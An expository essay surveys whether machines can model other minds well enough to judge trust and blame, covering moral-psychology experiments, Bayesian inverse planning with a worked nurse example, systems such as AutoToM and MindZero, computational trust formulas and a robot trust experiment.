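# Whether machines can model other minds well enough to judge trust and moral responsibility

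## What it means to model a mind, to trust and to hold responsible

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. People depend on it when they decide whom to trust and whom to blame, since the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. Some computer scientists have tried to program this capacity into machines. Others test how much of it language models (the systems behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of text) have picked up without such programming. Whether a machine can use theory of mind to judge trust and moral responsibility is partly an empirical question and partly a question about what it means to trust, to blame and to know a mind.

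A story that psychologists often use shows why a person's state of mind matters when we judge what they did. Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker. She pours some coffee and adds powder from a container marked "sugar" to her co-worker's cup. The powder is poison, and the co-worker dies. If Grace had believed the powder was poison and added it anyway, her action and its result would have been the same, but hardly anyone would judge her the same way. *Mind attribution is for morality* (Young and Waytz, 2013) compares the accident with the reverse case, in which the powder is sugar but the container is marked "toxic". Grace believes the label and adds the powder anyway, and the co-worker drinks the coffee unharmed.

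Crossing what Grace believes with what happens gives four cases. In a 2007 experiment by Liane Young and others, which May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, summarises, people tended to call Grace's act wrong in both cases where she believed the powder was poison, and permissible in both where she believed it was sugar. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, asked about blame instead. They gave 15 young adults 24 stories built on this plan and had them rate how much moral blame the character deserved, from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot). The average ratings were:

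| | No harm results | Harm results |
|---|---|---|
| Character believes the act is harmless | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Character believes the act is harmful | 2.9 | 3.7 |

A guilty belief raises blame by about a point and a half, and actual harm raises it by about half as much, so people blame the failed poisoner more than the person who killed by accident. The sample was only fifteen people, but Young and Waytz report that this ordering is nearly universal across studies with similar stories.

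The accident still draws more blame than the case where nothing goes wrong, although Grace's belief is equally innocent in both. Young and Waytz think people are still judging her mental state, because they find her mistake less reasonable once someone has died, as if she ought to have checked. That is probably only part of the explanation. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that severe harm makes people infer more carelessness and also raises the penalty directly, even when researchers control for perceived carelessness. They also cite Cushman (2008), who found that judgments of how wrong an act was depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on the harm caused. A machine whose judgments of wrongness match people's may therefore still fail to match their judgments of blame.

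Some verdicts don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Courts generally hold a party liable for breaking a contract whatever that party intended, and many jurisdictions now hold owners liable for a dog's first bite even if they had no reason to think the dog dangerous. A program could settle such cases without a theory of mind. People also vary in how much they consider mental states. Kupfer and colleagues report that distraction pushes people towards judging by outcomes. They also report that participants in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than participants in eight small-scale societies, though the details of the case mattered everywhere.

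### Knowing what someone believes

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which participants predict what someone with a false belief will do. *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018) retells the classic version, in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and his mother later moves it to a drawer. Asked where Maxi will look, children of about four say the cupboard, while younger ones usually say the drawer, where the chocolate is. The belief has to be false because if it were true, a child could answer correctly from the chocolate's location without thinking about Maxi.

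Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and a belief's order is its level of nesting. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard" is first order, and "his mother thinks Maxi thinks it is in the cupboard" is second order. Judging honesty often requires reasoning about second-order beliefs. If his mother tells Maxi that the chocolate is still in the cupboard, whether she is deceiving him depends on what she knows and on what she expects him to believe.

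Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people model other minds. One, theory-theory, holds that people have general knowledge of how beliefs, desires and actions are related, and apply it much as they apply a rough knowledge of physics to a thrown ball. On this account, a child who begins to pass the false-belief task has learned that people act on what they believe even when it is untrue.

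Simulation theorists hold that people use their own minds as the model, predicting what Maxi will do by imagining themselves in his place and working out what they would do. On this account, people typically go wrong when they fail to set aside what they themselves know, and so predict that Maxi will go to the drawer.

Passing the false-belief test does not guarantee sensible judgments of blame. Young and Waytz point out that five-year-olds can understand false beliefs and yet judge someone who causes harm because of a false belief about as harshly as someone who does it on purpose. Children begin to forgive accidents fully at around seven. One reading is that representing a belief and giving it due weight in a moral judgment are separate abilities. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that young children may instead understand the innocent intention well enough but care more about whether people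 are careful. Either way, a machine's high score on stories like Maxi's would not show how it would judge Grace.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that only trust can be betrayed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a shelf gives way, the people who relied on it to hold their books are disappointed but not betrayed. On the encyclopedia's account, to trust someone is to be vulnerable to them and to count on both their competence and their willingness to do the thing in question.

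We can often judge someone's competence from their track record, but willingness is harder to judge because it concerns what they want and intend. A cashier whose till has balanced every night for a year may be honest, or may just know there is a camera above the till. The record looks the same in both cases while the camera works. An employer who keeps the camera running can rely on the cashier without trusting them, but needs some view of the cashier's motives to judge whether it would be safe to remove the camera.

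Views of this kind also affect how people assign blame. Tsoi and Young describe an experiment in which an investor gave a trustee between one and four units of money, the sum was tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. Players then read descriptions of harmful things their partners had supposedly done in the past, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater. The descriptions did not mention intentions, but players rated the same acts as more intentional and more blameworthy when the partner had played unfairly. Conduct in a game is some evidence about a person's motives elsewhere, though how much it shows about an unrelated act like shrinking a sweater is debatable.

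### From causing harm to deserving blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, leave the word "responsible" out of their model of blame because researchers have used it to mean causing an outcome, foreseeing it, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and simply being to blame. This section distinguishes two senses. Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act brought about an outcome, whatever the agent knew or wanted. Moral responsibility is accountability, or eligibility for praise or blame, in the sense given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, and it depends partly on what the agent knows.

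Blame requires more than responsibility. A driver who swerves across a lawn to miss a child is responsible for the damaged flower bed but fully justified. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a military example to separate causing harm from being to blame for it. During an exercise, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway. A soldier who also knows carries out the order, and the workers are hurt. All three helped to cause the injuries, but only the platoon leader both knew about the workers and had a choice, since the soldier was under orders.

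*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the most detailed psychological account of how people judge blame for a harm, called the path model. In this model, a person first notices that an event has violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, they may be upset, but there is nobody to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the agent brought the event about intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

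If people judge an act intentional, they next consider the agent's reasons, and they blame the agent only slightly if those reasons justify the act and heavily otherwise. A schoolboy who hurts another boy to protect his sister from a bully gets less blame than one who wanted a fight. If people judge the event unintentional, they ask instead whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have done so (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. For example, people can blame a dog's owner for a bite because the owner had a duty to keep the dog on a lead and was able to do so.

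Grace's accident falls on the unintentional branch. She caused the death without meaning to and had some duty to be careful with powders in a chemical factory, so her blame depends on whether she could have known the powder was poisonous. A label saying "sugar" largely excuses her, unless a guide had warned her about the labels. The failed poisoning is odder, because an observer can't tell that putting sugar in coffee violated a norm without knowing that Grace thought it was poison. The observer therefore has to infer her mental state before the first step of the path, as well as where the path splits into intentional and unintentional acts.

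Some psychologists dispute this order, arguing that people condemn first and then adjust their picture of the agent's mind to fit. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which a speeding driver causes an accident. People attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though the driving and the crash were identical. Malle and colleagues' model allows for such motivated reasoning. If it is common, though, their model describes how people should assign blame better than it describes how they do.

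### Judging and doing

Much of the dispute about machines depends on a distinction that everyday speech blurs, between judging someone trustworthy and trusting them. Judging someone trustworthy means holding a belief about how they will act and why, while trusting them means making oneself dependent on them. When a bank lends to an applicant its software has scored as a safe borrower, the software has made the judgment, but the bank could lose money. The same distinction applies to blame. Judging someone blameworthy means reaching a conclusion about what they deserve, while blaming them means holding what they did against them.

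People, too, can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. Brink and Nelkin (2022), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, note that someone may be blameworthy even when blaming them would be inappropriate, for instance because it would do more harm than good or because the would-be blamer is guilty of the same thing. Malle and colleagues make a similar distinction between privately judging that someone is to blame and publicly saying so. It is not quite the same distinction, because a person can hold a grudge for years without expressing it, and a press officer can read out a condemnation without feeling anything.

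The gap between judging someone blameworthy and blaming them depends on what blame is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pamela Hieronymi's theory identifies blame mainly with a judgment, while R. Jay Wallace's identifies it mainly with an emotion, a response to the ill will in what someone did. If Hieronymi is right, a machine that really judges someone blameworthy already has most of what blaming takes, whereas on Wallace's theory it would also need the emotion, however accurate its judgment.

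### Four answers, and what "well enough" means

Researchers and philosophers have given several answers on whether machines can model minds well enough to judge trust and responsibility, and not all of them conflict. Builders of explicit models of minds think a program can be designed to represent what a person believes and wants, infer both from what the person does, and use them to calculate how far that person deserves trust or blame. Others hold that language models have already learned to do this from human writing. Yu and colleagues put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame to 32 language models and found that the models' answers partly agreed with those of two psychology experts, and that larger models agreed more.

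Sceptics reply that language models reach the answers by shortcuts, using features of a story that usually accompany the right verdict. For example, a system that had learned to excuse people in stories about wrong labels would excuse Grace for the attempted murder as well as the accident, because the label is wrong in both. Finally, some philosophers grant that a machine can calculate such verdicts but deny that it can understand, trust or blame, and someone who builds explicit models could agree with them.

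These camps also tend to have different standards in mind. The easiest standard to measure is whether a machine predicts the verdicts people give. A researcher can count how often its answers match a survey's, but a machine that matched perfectly would also reproduce people's prejudices. In one American study in Kupfer and colleagues' review, strong partisans gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side, so a machine that predicts their verdicts well has to give it less weight too.

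A stricter standard requires the machine to base its verdicts on the right facts, namely what the agent believed, what they intended, and what they could have prevented. People already hold one another to something like this. Malle and colleagues observe that someone who blames a person has to be ready to say why, whereas someone who calls an act wrong can decline to explain. The natural way to check a machine is to change one fact at a time. For example, a tester could correct the label on the container, leave the rest of the story alone, and see whether the verdict on Grace changes and in which direction. A machine could do well on this standard and still disagree with many of the people in the survey.

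A machine that judges responsibility must also act well on its verdicts. Yu and colleagues list some ways to fail at this, including mental-health advice that blames the victim and content moderation that treats the target of abuse as the offender. Brink and Nelkin's cases suggest that even when a verdict is correct, the right response can be to say nothing. The tolerable error rate also depends on the job. Being right nine times in ten might be good enough for sorting complaints that a person will read anyway, but it would be unacceptable in a criminal court.

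## The view that reading a mind is inference from behaviour to beliefs and goals

Nobody can observe beliefs or desires directly, so an observer has to work them out from what a person does. One group of cognitive scientists holds that observers do this by statistical inference, of a kind a computer can carry out. On their account, the observer has a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and uses it to find the beliefs and desires that would have led to an observed action. This version of theory-theory makes numerical predictions, so researchers can check it against what people conclude.

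Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, worked out an early version of this inference for goals. Beliefs make the problem harder, because an action depends on beliefs and desires together. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student, Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and wanted the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. All three explanations fit the walk, so an observer needs some way of weighing them.

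### Planning in reverse

Baker and his co-authors use inverse planning, which means inferring the beliefs and goals that would best explain an observed action, on the assumption that the agent acts roughly rationally. It starts from ordinary planning. Suppose a program already has an agent's beliefs, as a probability for each way the world might be, and the agent's desires, as a number for how much each outcome is worth to them. The program can then calculate the expected value of every available action. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the action with the highest value. Real people don't, so the model gives each action a probability by a rule called softmax:

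P(action | belief, desire) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

"Value" here means the value the agent expects, given what they believe. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Bayes' rule then turns the calculation round:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

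The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of belief and desire, then scales the results so they add up to one. P(action | belief, desire) measures how well a combination explains the action, and P(belief, desire), the prior, measures how plausible the combination was before the action was observed. The book under Harold's arm changes the prior, since people carrying a book due tomorrow are more likely to want to return one.

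The agent in these models also updates its beliefs from what it sees, again by Bayes' rule, and chooses its next action based on the updated beliefs. The formal framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description in AI of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole situation.

### How closely the model matches people

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the model with short animations. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In one animation the student sees the Korean truck, walks past it, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted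 Mexican food most and had expected to find it round the corner, although the Mexican truck never appears.

The researchers varied which trucks were present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the route, which gave 78 scenarios. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the hidden spot. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of some simpler programs. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

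| Program | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The program that assumes the student is well informed is bad at inferring even the student's desires. This supports the view's central claim that an observer can't work out what someone wants without also working out what they believe.

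The motion rule contains no beliefs or desires, yet it predicted people's ratings of belief about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fell into two clumps and missed the finer differences. They also had to fit ten weights to make it work in this experiment, and 48 new ones for the next. In that next experiment, 176 participants saw a route but no food carts, and had to infer where each cart stood. The full model scored 0.91 and the motion rule 0.61. The full model clearly does better on desires and generalizes better to a new task, but its advantage is weakest on beliefs, which matter a great deal to blame.

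The figures in the table also cover only 73 of the 78 scenarios. The researchers left out the other five because no combination of belief and desire would have made the student's route sensible. Baker and colleagues plotted such cases in their 2011 paper and found that they accounted for most of the model's largest errors. The student was a moving triangle with no real desires, so the correlations measure only how well the model agreed with viewers' judgments.

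### A nurse and two bottles

The same arithmetic works for a case where someone might be to blame. Overnight, a hospital pharmacy swaps two bottles on a shelf and posts a notice. In the morning a nurse takes the bottle from the usual place, and the drug harms her patient. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking that she means to help with probability 0.99 and knows of the swap with probability 0.2, and treats these as independent. The investigator also assumes that she takes this bottle with probability 0.95 if it suits her aim given what she knows, and 0.05 if it doesn't. (With two bottles to choose from, softmax gives those figures when β times the difference in value is about 2.9.)

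| Her aim | Knows of the swap | Probability beforehand | Chance of taking this bottle | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | No | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.984 |
| Help | Yes | 0.198 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Harm | No | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Harm | Yes | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

An honest mistake is almost certainly the explanation, with a posterior probability of 0.984, compared with 0.0025 for knowing harm. Her action has the same probability, 0.95, under both explanations, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. If the investigator had started with all four combinations equally likely, an honest mistake and knowing harm would each have had a posterior probability of 0.475.

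Now suppose a log shows that she had read the notice. If reading it means she knew of the swap, the rows marked "No" drop out, and the probability that she meant harm rises from 0.003 to 0.16. A slip is still about five times as likely as malice, though how blameworthy a slip would make her is a separate calculation. The investigator changed one fact, and the answer moved in the right direction without a rule about notices and motives. Being able to update this way is probably the best argument for using an explicit model in judgments of responsibility. An explicit model also lets people who disagree with the answer point to the number they would change.

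### What a model needs for trust and blame

The nurse model contains one belief and one goal. A model that could support real judgments of trust and responsibility would need much more.

A machine that judges moral responsibility would have to represent ignorance as well as false belief. A nurse may be sure she has the right bottle, suspect a swap and not bother to check, or never have thought of a swap. The food-truck model can distinguish the nurse who is sure from the one who suspects a swap, because it represents beliefs as probabilities. But its agent assigns a probability to every possibility the modeller has listed, so the model can't represent someone who has never thought of one of them.

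The nurse might know about the swap and still not foresee harm, because she thought the two drugs were interchangeable. Her abilities matter too, since the right bottle may have been in a locked cupboard, and an employer deciding whether to trust her needs to know whether she can do the job. The investigator also needs to know whether she was aware of her duties, such as the rule that nurses on that ward must read the noticeboard before a shift. A program could correctly infer her beliefs about the bottles and her wishes for the patient without having any information about her duty to read the board.

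People act on their beliefs about what others think of them. A nurse who expects an investigation may say she never saw the notice. How much to believe her depends partly on whether she thinks the investigator has the log.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers a general account to compare with this list. Cuzzolin defines machine theory of mind as a learning problem. At any given time, a process f takes an agent, or a class of agents, and produces a model m of them. The model takes a situation and produces "insights" about the agent, such as an intention, a likely next decision or an emotional state. Cuzzolin adds eight principles that such a system should follow:

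1. It keeps updating its models from experience.
2. Where it has no evidence about someone, it starts by simulating them with its own thinking.
3. It learns both by watching and by interacting.
4. It combines simulation with the testing of hypotheses.
5. It seeks new evidence to settle ambiguities.
6. It handles beliefs about beliefs.
7. It produces many kinds of output.
8. It allows for the uncertainty that comes from never seeing mental states directly.

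Some of these principles suit the nurse's case well. Under Principle 5, the investigator would check the log, which is far more informative than watching her take another bottle. Principle 6 covers what she thinks the investigator knows. But no principle mentions foresight, ability or duties. Cuzzolin leaves the list of insights open, so a designer could add them, but a system could also satisfy all eight principles without representing what the nurse was supposed to do. Principle 8 concerns the observer's uncertainty about the nurse, so it doesn't cover her own ignorance about the bottles.

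Principle 2 could even do harm here. A hospital system that has the notice in its own records, and models an unfamiliar nurse on itself, might assume that she knew about the swap, much as a young child expects Maxi to go to the drawer. Because of these gaps, satisfying Cuzzolin's definition wouldn't by itself make a machine fit to judge anyone. The gaps aren't errors, since the principles describe theory of mind in general, with uses such as self-driving cars in mind.

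### Models inside models

Programs can already handle beliefs about beliefs. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system with a theory of mind must at least infer others' beliefs from observations, use those beliefs to predict behaviour, and handle nested beliefs such as "you believe that he believes". Its example is PsychSim, a platform for simulating social interaction. Each PsychSim agent models itself and every other agent as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and these models can contain further models. To choose an action, the agent simulates how the others would respond to each of its options. To interpret another agent's action, it compares how well different models of that agent would have predicted it.

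In the hospital, the pharmacist might post a notice instead of telephoning the ward because she expects the nurse to read the board. The nurse might skip the board because she expects the pharmacy to telephone about anything dangerous. The pharmacist then holds a false second-order belief, that the nurse knows about the swap. An investigator who modelled only the nurse's belief about the bottle would miss that each was relying on the other to communicate the warning. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) points out that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by cause and effect, can't represent this kind of nesting, where one person makes inferences about another's inferences, whereas probabilistic programs can.

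Nested models take a lot of computation, so PsychSim agents usually model others more simply than themselves. They leave out variables that have little effect on their own payoffs. That makes sense for prediction but is risky for judging blame. For example, a stock-keeping program that only has to track which bottles are running low could leave out the nurse's motives, and then it couldn't be used to judge whether she meant harm.

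More nesting does not always help. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites simulations in which higher-order reasoning helped in unpredictable negotiations but could be a handicap in simpler ones. In those, it uses up computation and can give a false conclusion if it stops at the wrong level. Gurney also describes an American defence programme that built AI coaches with theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The tasks turned out to need so little social interaction that the ability was largely redundant.

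Earlier researchers had written the planning model by hand, but in 2018 researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents' behaviour from examples. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) credits ToMnet with introducing the learned approach and showing that it could generalise across agents. However, a network trained only to predict behaviour doesn't have to distinguish beliefs from desires, which judging blame requires. The 2026 system therefore outputs separate probabilities for each, and its designers test it by changing one mental state at a time. In the nurse's case, that would mean changing what she knows while keeping her aim the same.

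### What the modeller leaves out

A common objection to inverse planning is that the modeller specifies much of the problem in advance. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of ways to recognise people's intentions, notes that Bayesian methods have relied on hand-specified goals and rules for how the world changes, which makes them hard to use on open-ended instructions in ordinary language. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds that people have to work out what options someone had before they can reason about the choice, and that standard tests skip this step.

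The calculation in the nurse's case assumed that a nurse who had read the notice still knew about the swap when she reached for the bottle. If one reader in ten forgets, the probability that she meant harm falls from 0.16 to 0.06, and the most likely explanation, with probability 0.64, is that she meant to help and forgot. The original model could not have produced this explanation from any amount of evidence, because its hypotheses did not include forgetting.

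Critics also object that people are not rational planners, and many psychology experiments support them. Baker and colleagues answer that walking towards food is an ancient task at which people may plan well, and that in other settings people might still assume others are rational even when they aren't. This is a good defence of inverse planning as a theory of how people read minds, but it does less to justify a machine that judges people, because a machine that copied the assumption would also copy the mistakes that follow from it.

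Softmax allows for some irrationality, but it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose a well-meaning nurse cares twice as much about getting the right bottle. The same formula then lowers her chance of a slip from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 360, and raises the probability that the nurse we are judging meant harm, given that she read the notice, from 0.16 to nearly 0.8. Assuming that well-meaning nurses are more devoted therefore makes this nurse look guiltier. That is unfair because slips are moments of distraction, which devotion does little to prevent, rather than careless choices. A model for judging responsibility needs a separate account of slips, and evidence about how often they happen.

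Another objection is the amount of computation this inference requires. The nurse model has four combinations of aim and knowledge. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a mind would give more than a million combinations, and the program would have to work out what the agent would do in each. Baker and colleagues accept that exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general, and they used approximations even for the food trucks. They suggest that observers might alternate between inferring desires from a rough guess at the beliefs and using those desires to revise the guess. This weakens the objection to the view as an account of what observers compute, but anyone building a machine still has to find a way to reduce the computation.

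### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Several recent systems get hypotheses from a language model and weigh them with some form of inverse planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what its human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what the person did, so the robot doesn't have to calculate a perfect plan for every goal. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* uses large statistical models only to supply a short list of options the person might have considered, which a conventional inverse-planning model then evaluates.

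*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. Given a story and a question, a language model picks out the relevant events and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, discards the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another variable or considers earlier events in the story.

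In one example, a monkey nibbles a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the florist, Kavya, begins arranging them. The system's first model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it gives a 50 per cent chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. The system then adds her action and her goal. Her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't start arranging roses she knew to be damaged.

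On five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4 per cent on its own. When the researchers specified the mental variables by hand, AutoToM scored 82.7 per cent, so automating that step lowered the score by only 1.8 points. AutoToM's gain over GPT-4o was largest on a test with long descriptions of people moving about a household, where it scored 75.5 per cent against GPT-4o's 44. The added structure helped GPT-4o, but that model dates from 2024, and these results don't establish how much the structure would help the much stronger models released since.

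AutoToM does not need a hand-written list of hypotheses, but it can still miss relevant explanations. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, and overlooks variables that matter. It can add goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents, but not duties or abilities. It stops searching when it is confident enough, after a small penalty for each extra variable. At the threshold in the florist example, a model with two mental variables could stop once it gave one of two answers a probability of about 64 per cent. For the nurse who had read the notice, the simple model gives a slip a probability of 84 per cent, so by that standard the search would end before testing whether she had forgotten.

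AutoToM is also slow, because each question takes many calls to a language model. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with AutoToM, trains a model to do the inference in a single pass. During training, the model receives a record of someone's actions, generates several hypotheses about their beliefs or goals, and gives each a probability. The reward is higher when the hypotheses make the observed actions likely and were plausible to begin with, and there is a bonus for not settling on one hypothesis too early. The training examples don't need labels for the person's true state of mind, which is usually impossible to know. In grid worlds and simulated households, small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than the model-based systems. They also helped human users in real time.

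This may be all a machine needs to work out which blocks someone wants to put together, or which plates to fetch. But the nurse's action is equally likely whether she made an honest mistake or knowingly caused harm, so a system rewarded for explaining actions can tell the two apart only by its priors, meaning how probable it considered each beforehand. MindZero's grid-world training gives all hypotheses equal priors, which is harmless for questions about coloured blocks but on the ward would treat malice as being as probable as honest error. For household tasks, a language model can supply the priors, using common sense to rule out, say, putting food in the dishwasher. A prior about whether a particular nurse means well is a judgment of her character, or of people the model takes to be like her. A language model that has picked up a prejudice from human writing could introduce it through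 that prior, even if the rest of the calculation were correct.

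## How a machine can compute whom to trust

A program that has to estimate whether someone means well can start from what that person has done before. The simplest programs stop there. They count how often someone has kept their side of a bargain and never represent a belief or a motive. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a rule of this kind for online markets, where strangers trade and going to court can cost more than the goods are worth:

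score = (good results + 1) ÷ (all results + 2)

A seller with seven good sales and one bad one scores 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and a newcomer scores 0.5. The score is the probability that the next sale will go well, assuming every success rate was equally likely before the first sale. Jøsang and Ismail also give older results less weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the latest result counts in full, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter. They also give more weight to reports from people with good reputations.

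The rule works well as long as people keep behaving as they have. But the cashier who works under a camera scores 0.996 after 250 balanced nights, whether honest or not. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and by making honest sales first. Because those sales were honest, no way of counting them would have exposed the planned fraud.

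### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust cannot be reduced to a single number. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that calling a commercial risk "trust" adds nothing to the description. In one of their examples, an anxious father asks his son about the character and upbringing of the boy accompanying his daughter, not about the probability of an assault. A theory of trust ought to explain why those facts bear on the risk when the colour of the boy's car does not.

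On their account, one person trusts another for the sake of a particular goal. Suppose a ward manager wants a patient to get a drug at midnight. The manager trusts a nurse to give it if the manager believes that the nurse knows how, intends to do it, will stick to that intention, and will find the drug in the cupboard. The manager must also believe that relying on the nurse is better than not relying on anyone. Given those beliefs, the manager can delegate, which means making the nurse's action part of the manager's own plan. Castelfranchi and Falcone turn this into a formula:

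degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor is how sure the manager is of one belief, from 0 to 1. Say the manager is 0.95 sure that the drug will be there. One nurse is willing (0.95 for intention and persistence together) but may not know the procedure (0.6). A second nurse knows the procedure (0.95) but may not be willing to do it (0.6). Multiplying the three factors gives about 0.54 for each nurse. Training would help only the first nurse, but a manager who had only the product couldn't tell which nurse to train.

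The formula gives a degree, but the manager either delegates or doesn't. Castelfranchi and Falcone make that decision depend on what the goal is worth and on how much risk the manager will accept, including a limit on the possible damage. Above that limit the manager refuses however good the odds are. This is the gap between judging someone trustworthy and trusting them, written as a threshold. (Whether a program that crosses the threshold really trusts anyone is a separate dispute.)

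Researchers still build on the account. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares five theories of trust and calls this one particularly suitable for computation, and *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) uses it to test language models. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, rewrote the account in formal logic because they think numbers don't capture important properties of trust.

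Multiplying the factors is questionable because they often aren't independent. People who know they are bad at a task tend to put it off. A bigger problem is that the formula provides no way to obtain the numbers. The manager can test whether a nurse knows the procedure, but has to infer what the nurse intends.

### A robot that learns whose tips to follow

In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues built a robot meant to infer whom to trust. They copied an experiment in which the psychologist Kimberly Vanderbilt and others studied 90 children, 30 each aged three, four and five. The children watched a video of an adult telling another adult which of two boxes held a sticker. Some informants were helpers, who pointed to the right box, and the rest were trickers, who always pointed to the wrong one. The same informant then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds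 treated helpers and trickers differently.

In the robot version, a humanoid robot called Pepper sits across a table from a person, with two marked places, a and b, between them. The person puts the sticker on one of the places and gives the robot a tip, which is always right or always wrong depending on the part the researchers have assigned. The robot recognises faces and keeps a separate Bayesian network for each informant. The network has four nodes, each of which can be a or b:

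- where the informant believes the sticker is
- where the informant points
- where the robot believes the sticker is
- where the robot looks

The informant's belief influences where they point. Where the robot looks depends on the tip and on the robot's own belief.

Each informant first gives six tips, with the sticker three times in each place. The robot follows each tip, checks whether the sticker is there, and stores the episode. It can't observe what the informant believed, so the researchers made two versions of a rule that fills this in. When a tip is wrong, the "mature" robot records that the informant believed the opposite of what they indicated, while the "immature" robot records that they believed their own tip.

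After the six trials the robot has to use a tip without having seen the sticker. These are the probabilities it gives to looking in a when the informant points to a:

| | Helper | Tricker |
|---|---|---|
| Mature robot | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Immature robot | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The robot always looks in the place it calculates is more likely to hold the sticker. So when the tricker points to a, the mature robot looks in b and finds the sticker, while the immature one looks in a and finds nothing.

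Simple arithmetic reproduces the robot's figures, which seem cautious after six wrong tips out of six. As in the beta rule, one is added to each count. The tricker pointed to a three times, and each time the sticker was in b, so for that situation the robot puts the probability of a at (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.2. It has never seen the tricker point to a when the sticker was there, so for that situation it puts the probability of a at 0.5. The robot doesn't know which situation it is now in, and the average of the two is 0.35.

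The network can also work in reverse, predicting the tricker's belief and action from the sticker's location. When the mature robot can see the sticker in a, it gives a probability of 0.57 that the tricker believes the sticker is there and 0.62 that the tricker will point to b. The immature robot predicts that the tricker will point to a.

Vinanzi and colleagues correctly conclude that the two robots match the children with and without a mature theory of mind, but the researchers built in the difference between the robots. The result shows that a rule about recording beliefs is enough to produce the children's pattern, but not that children use such a rule.

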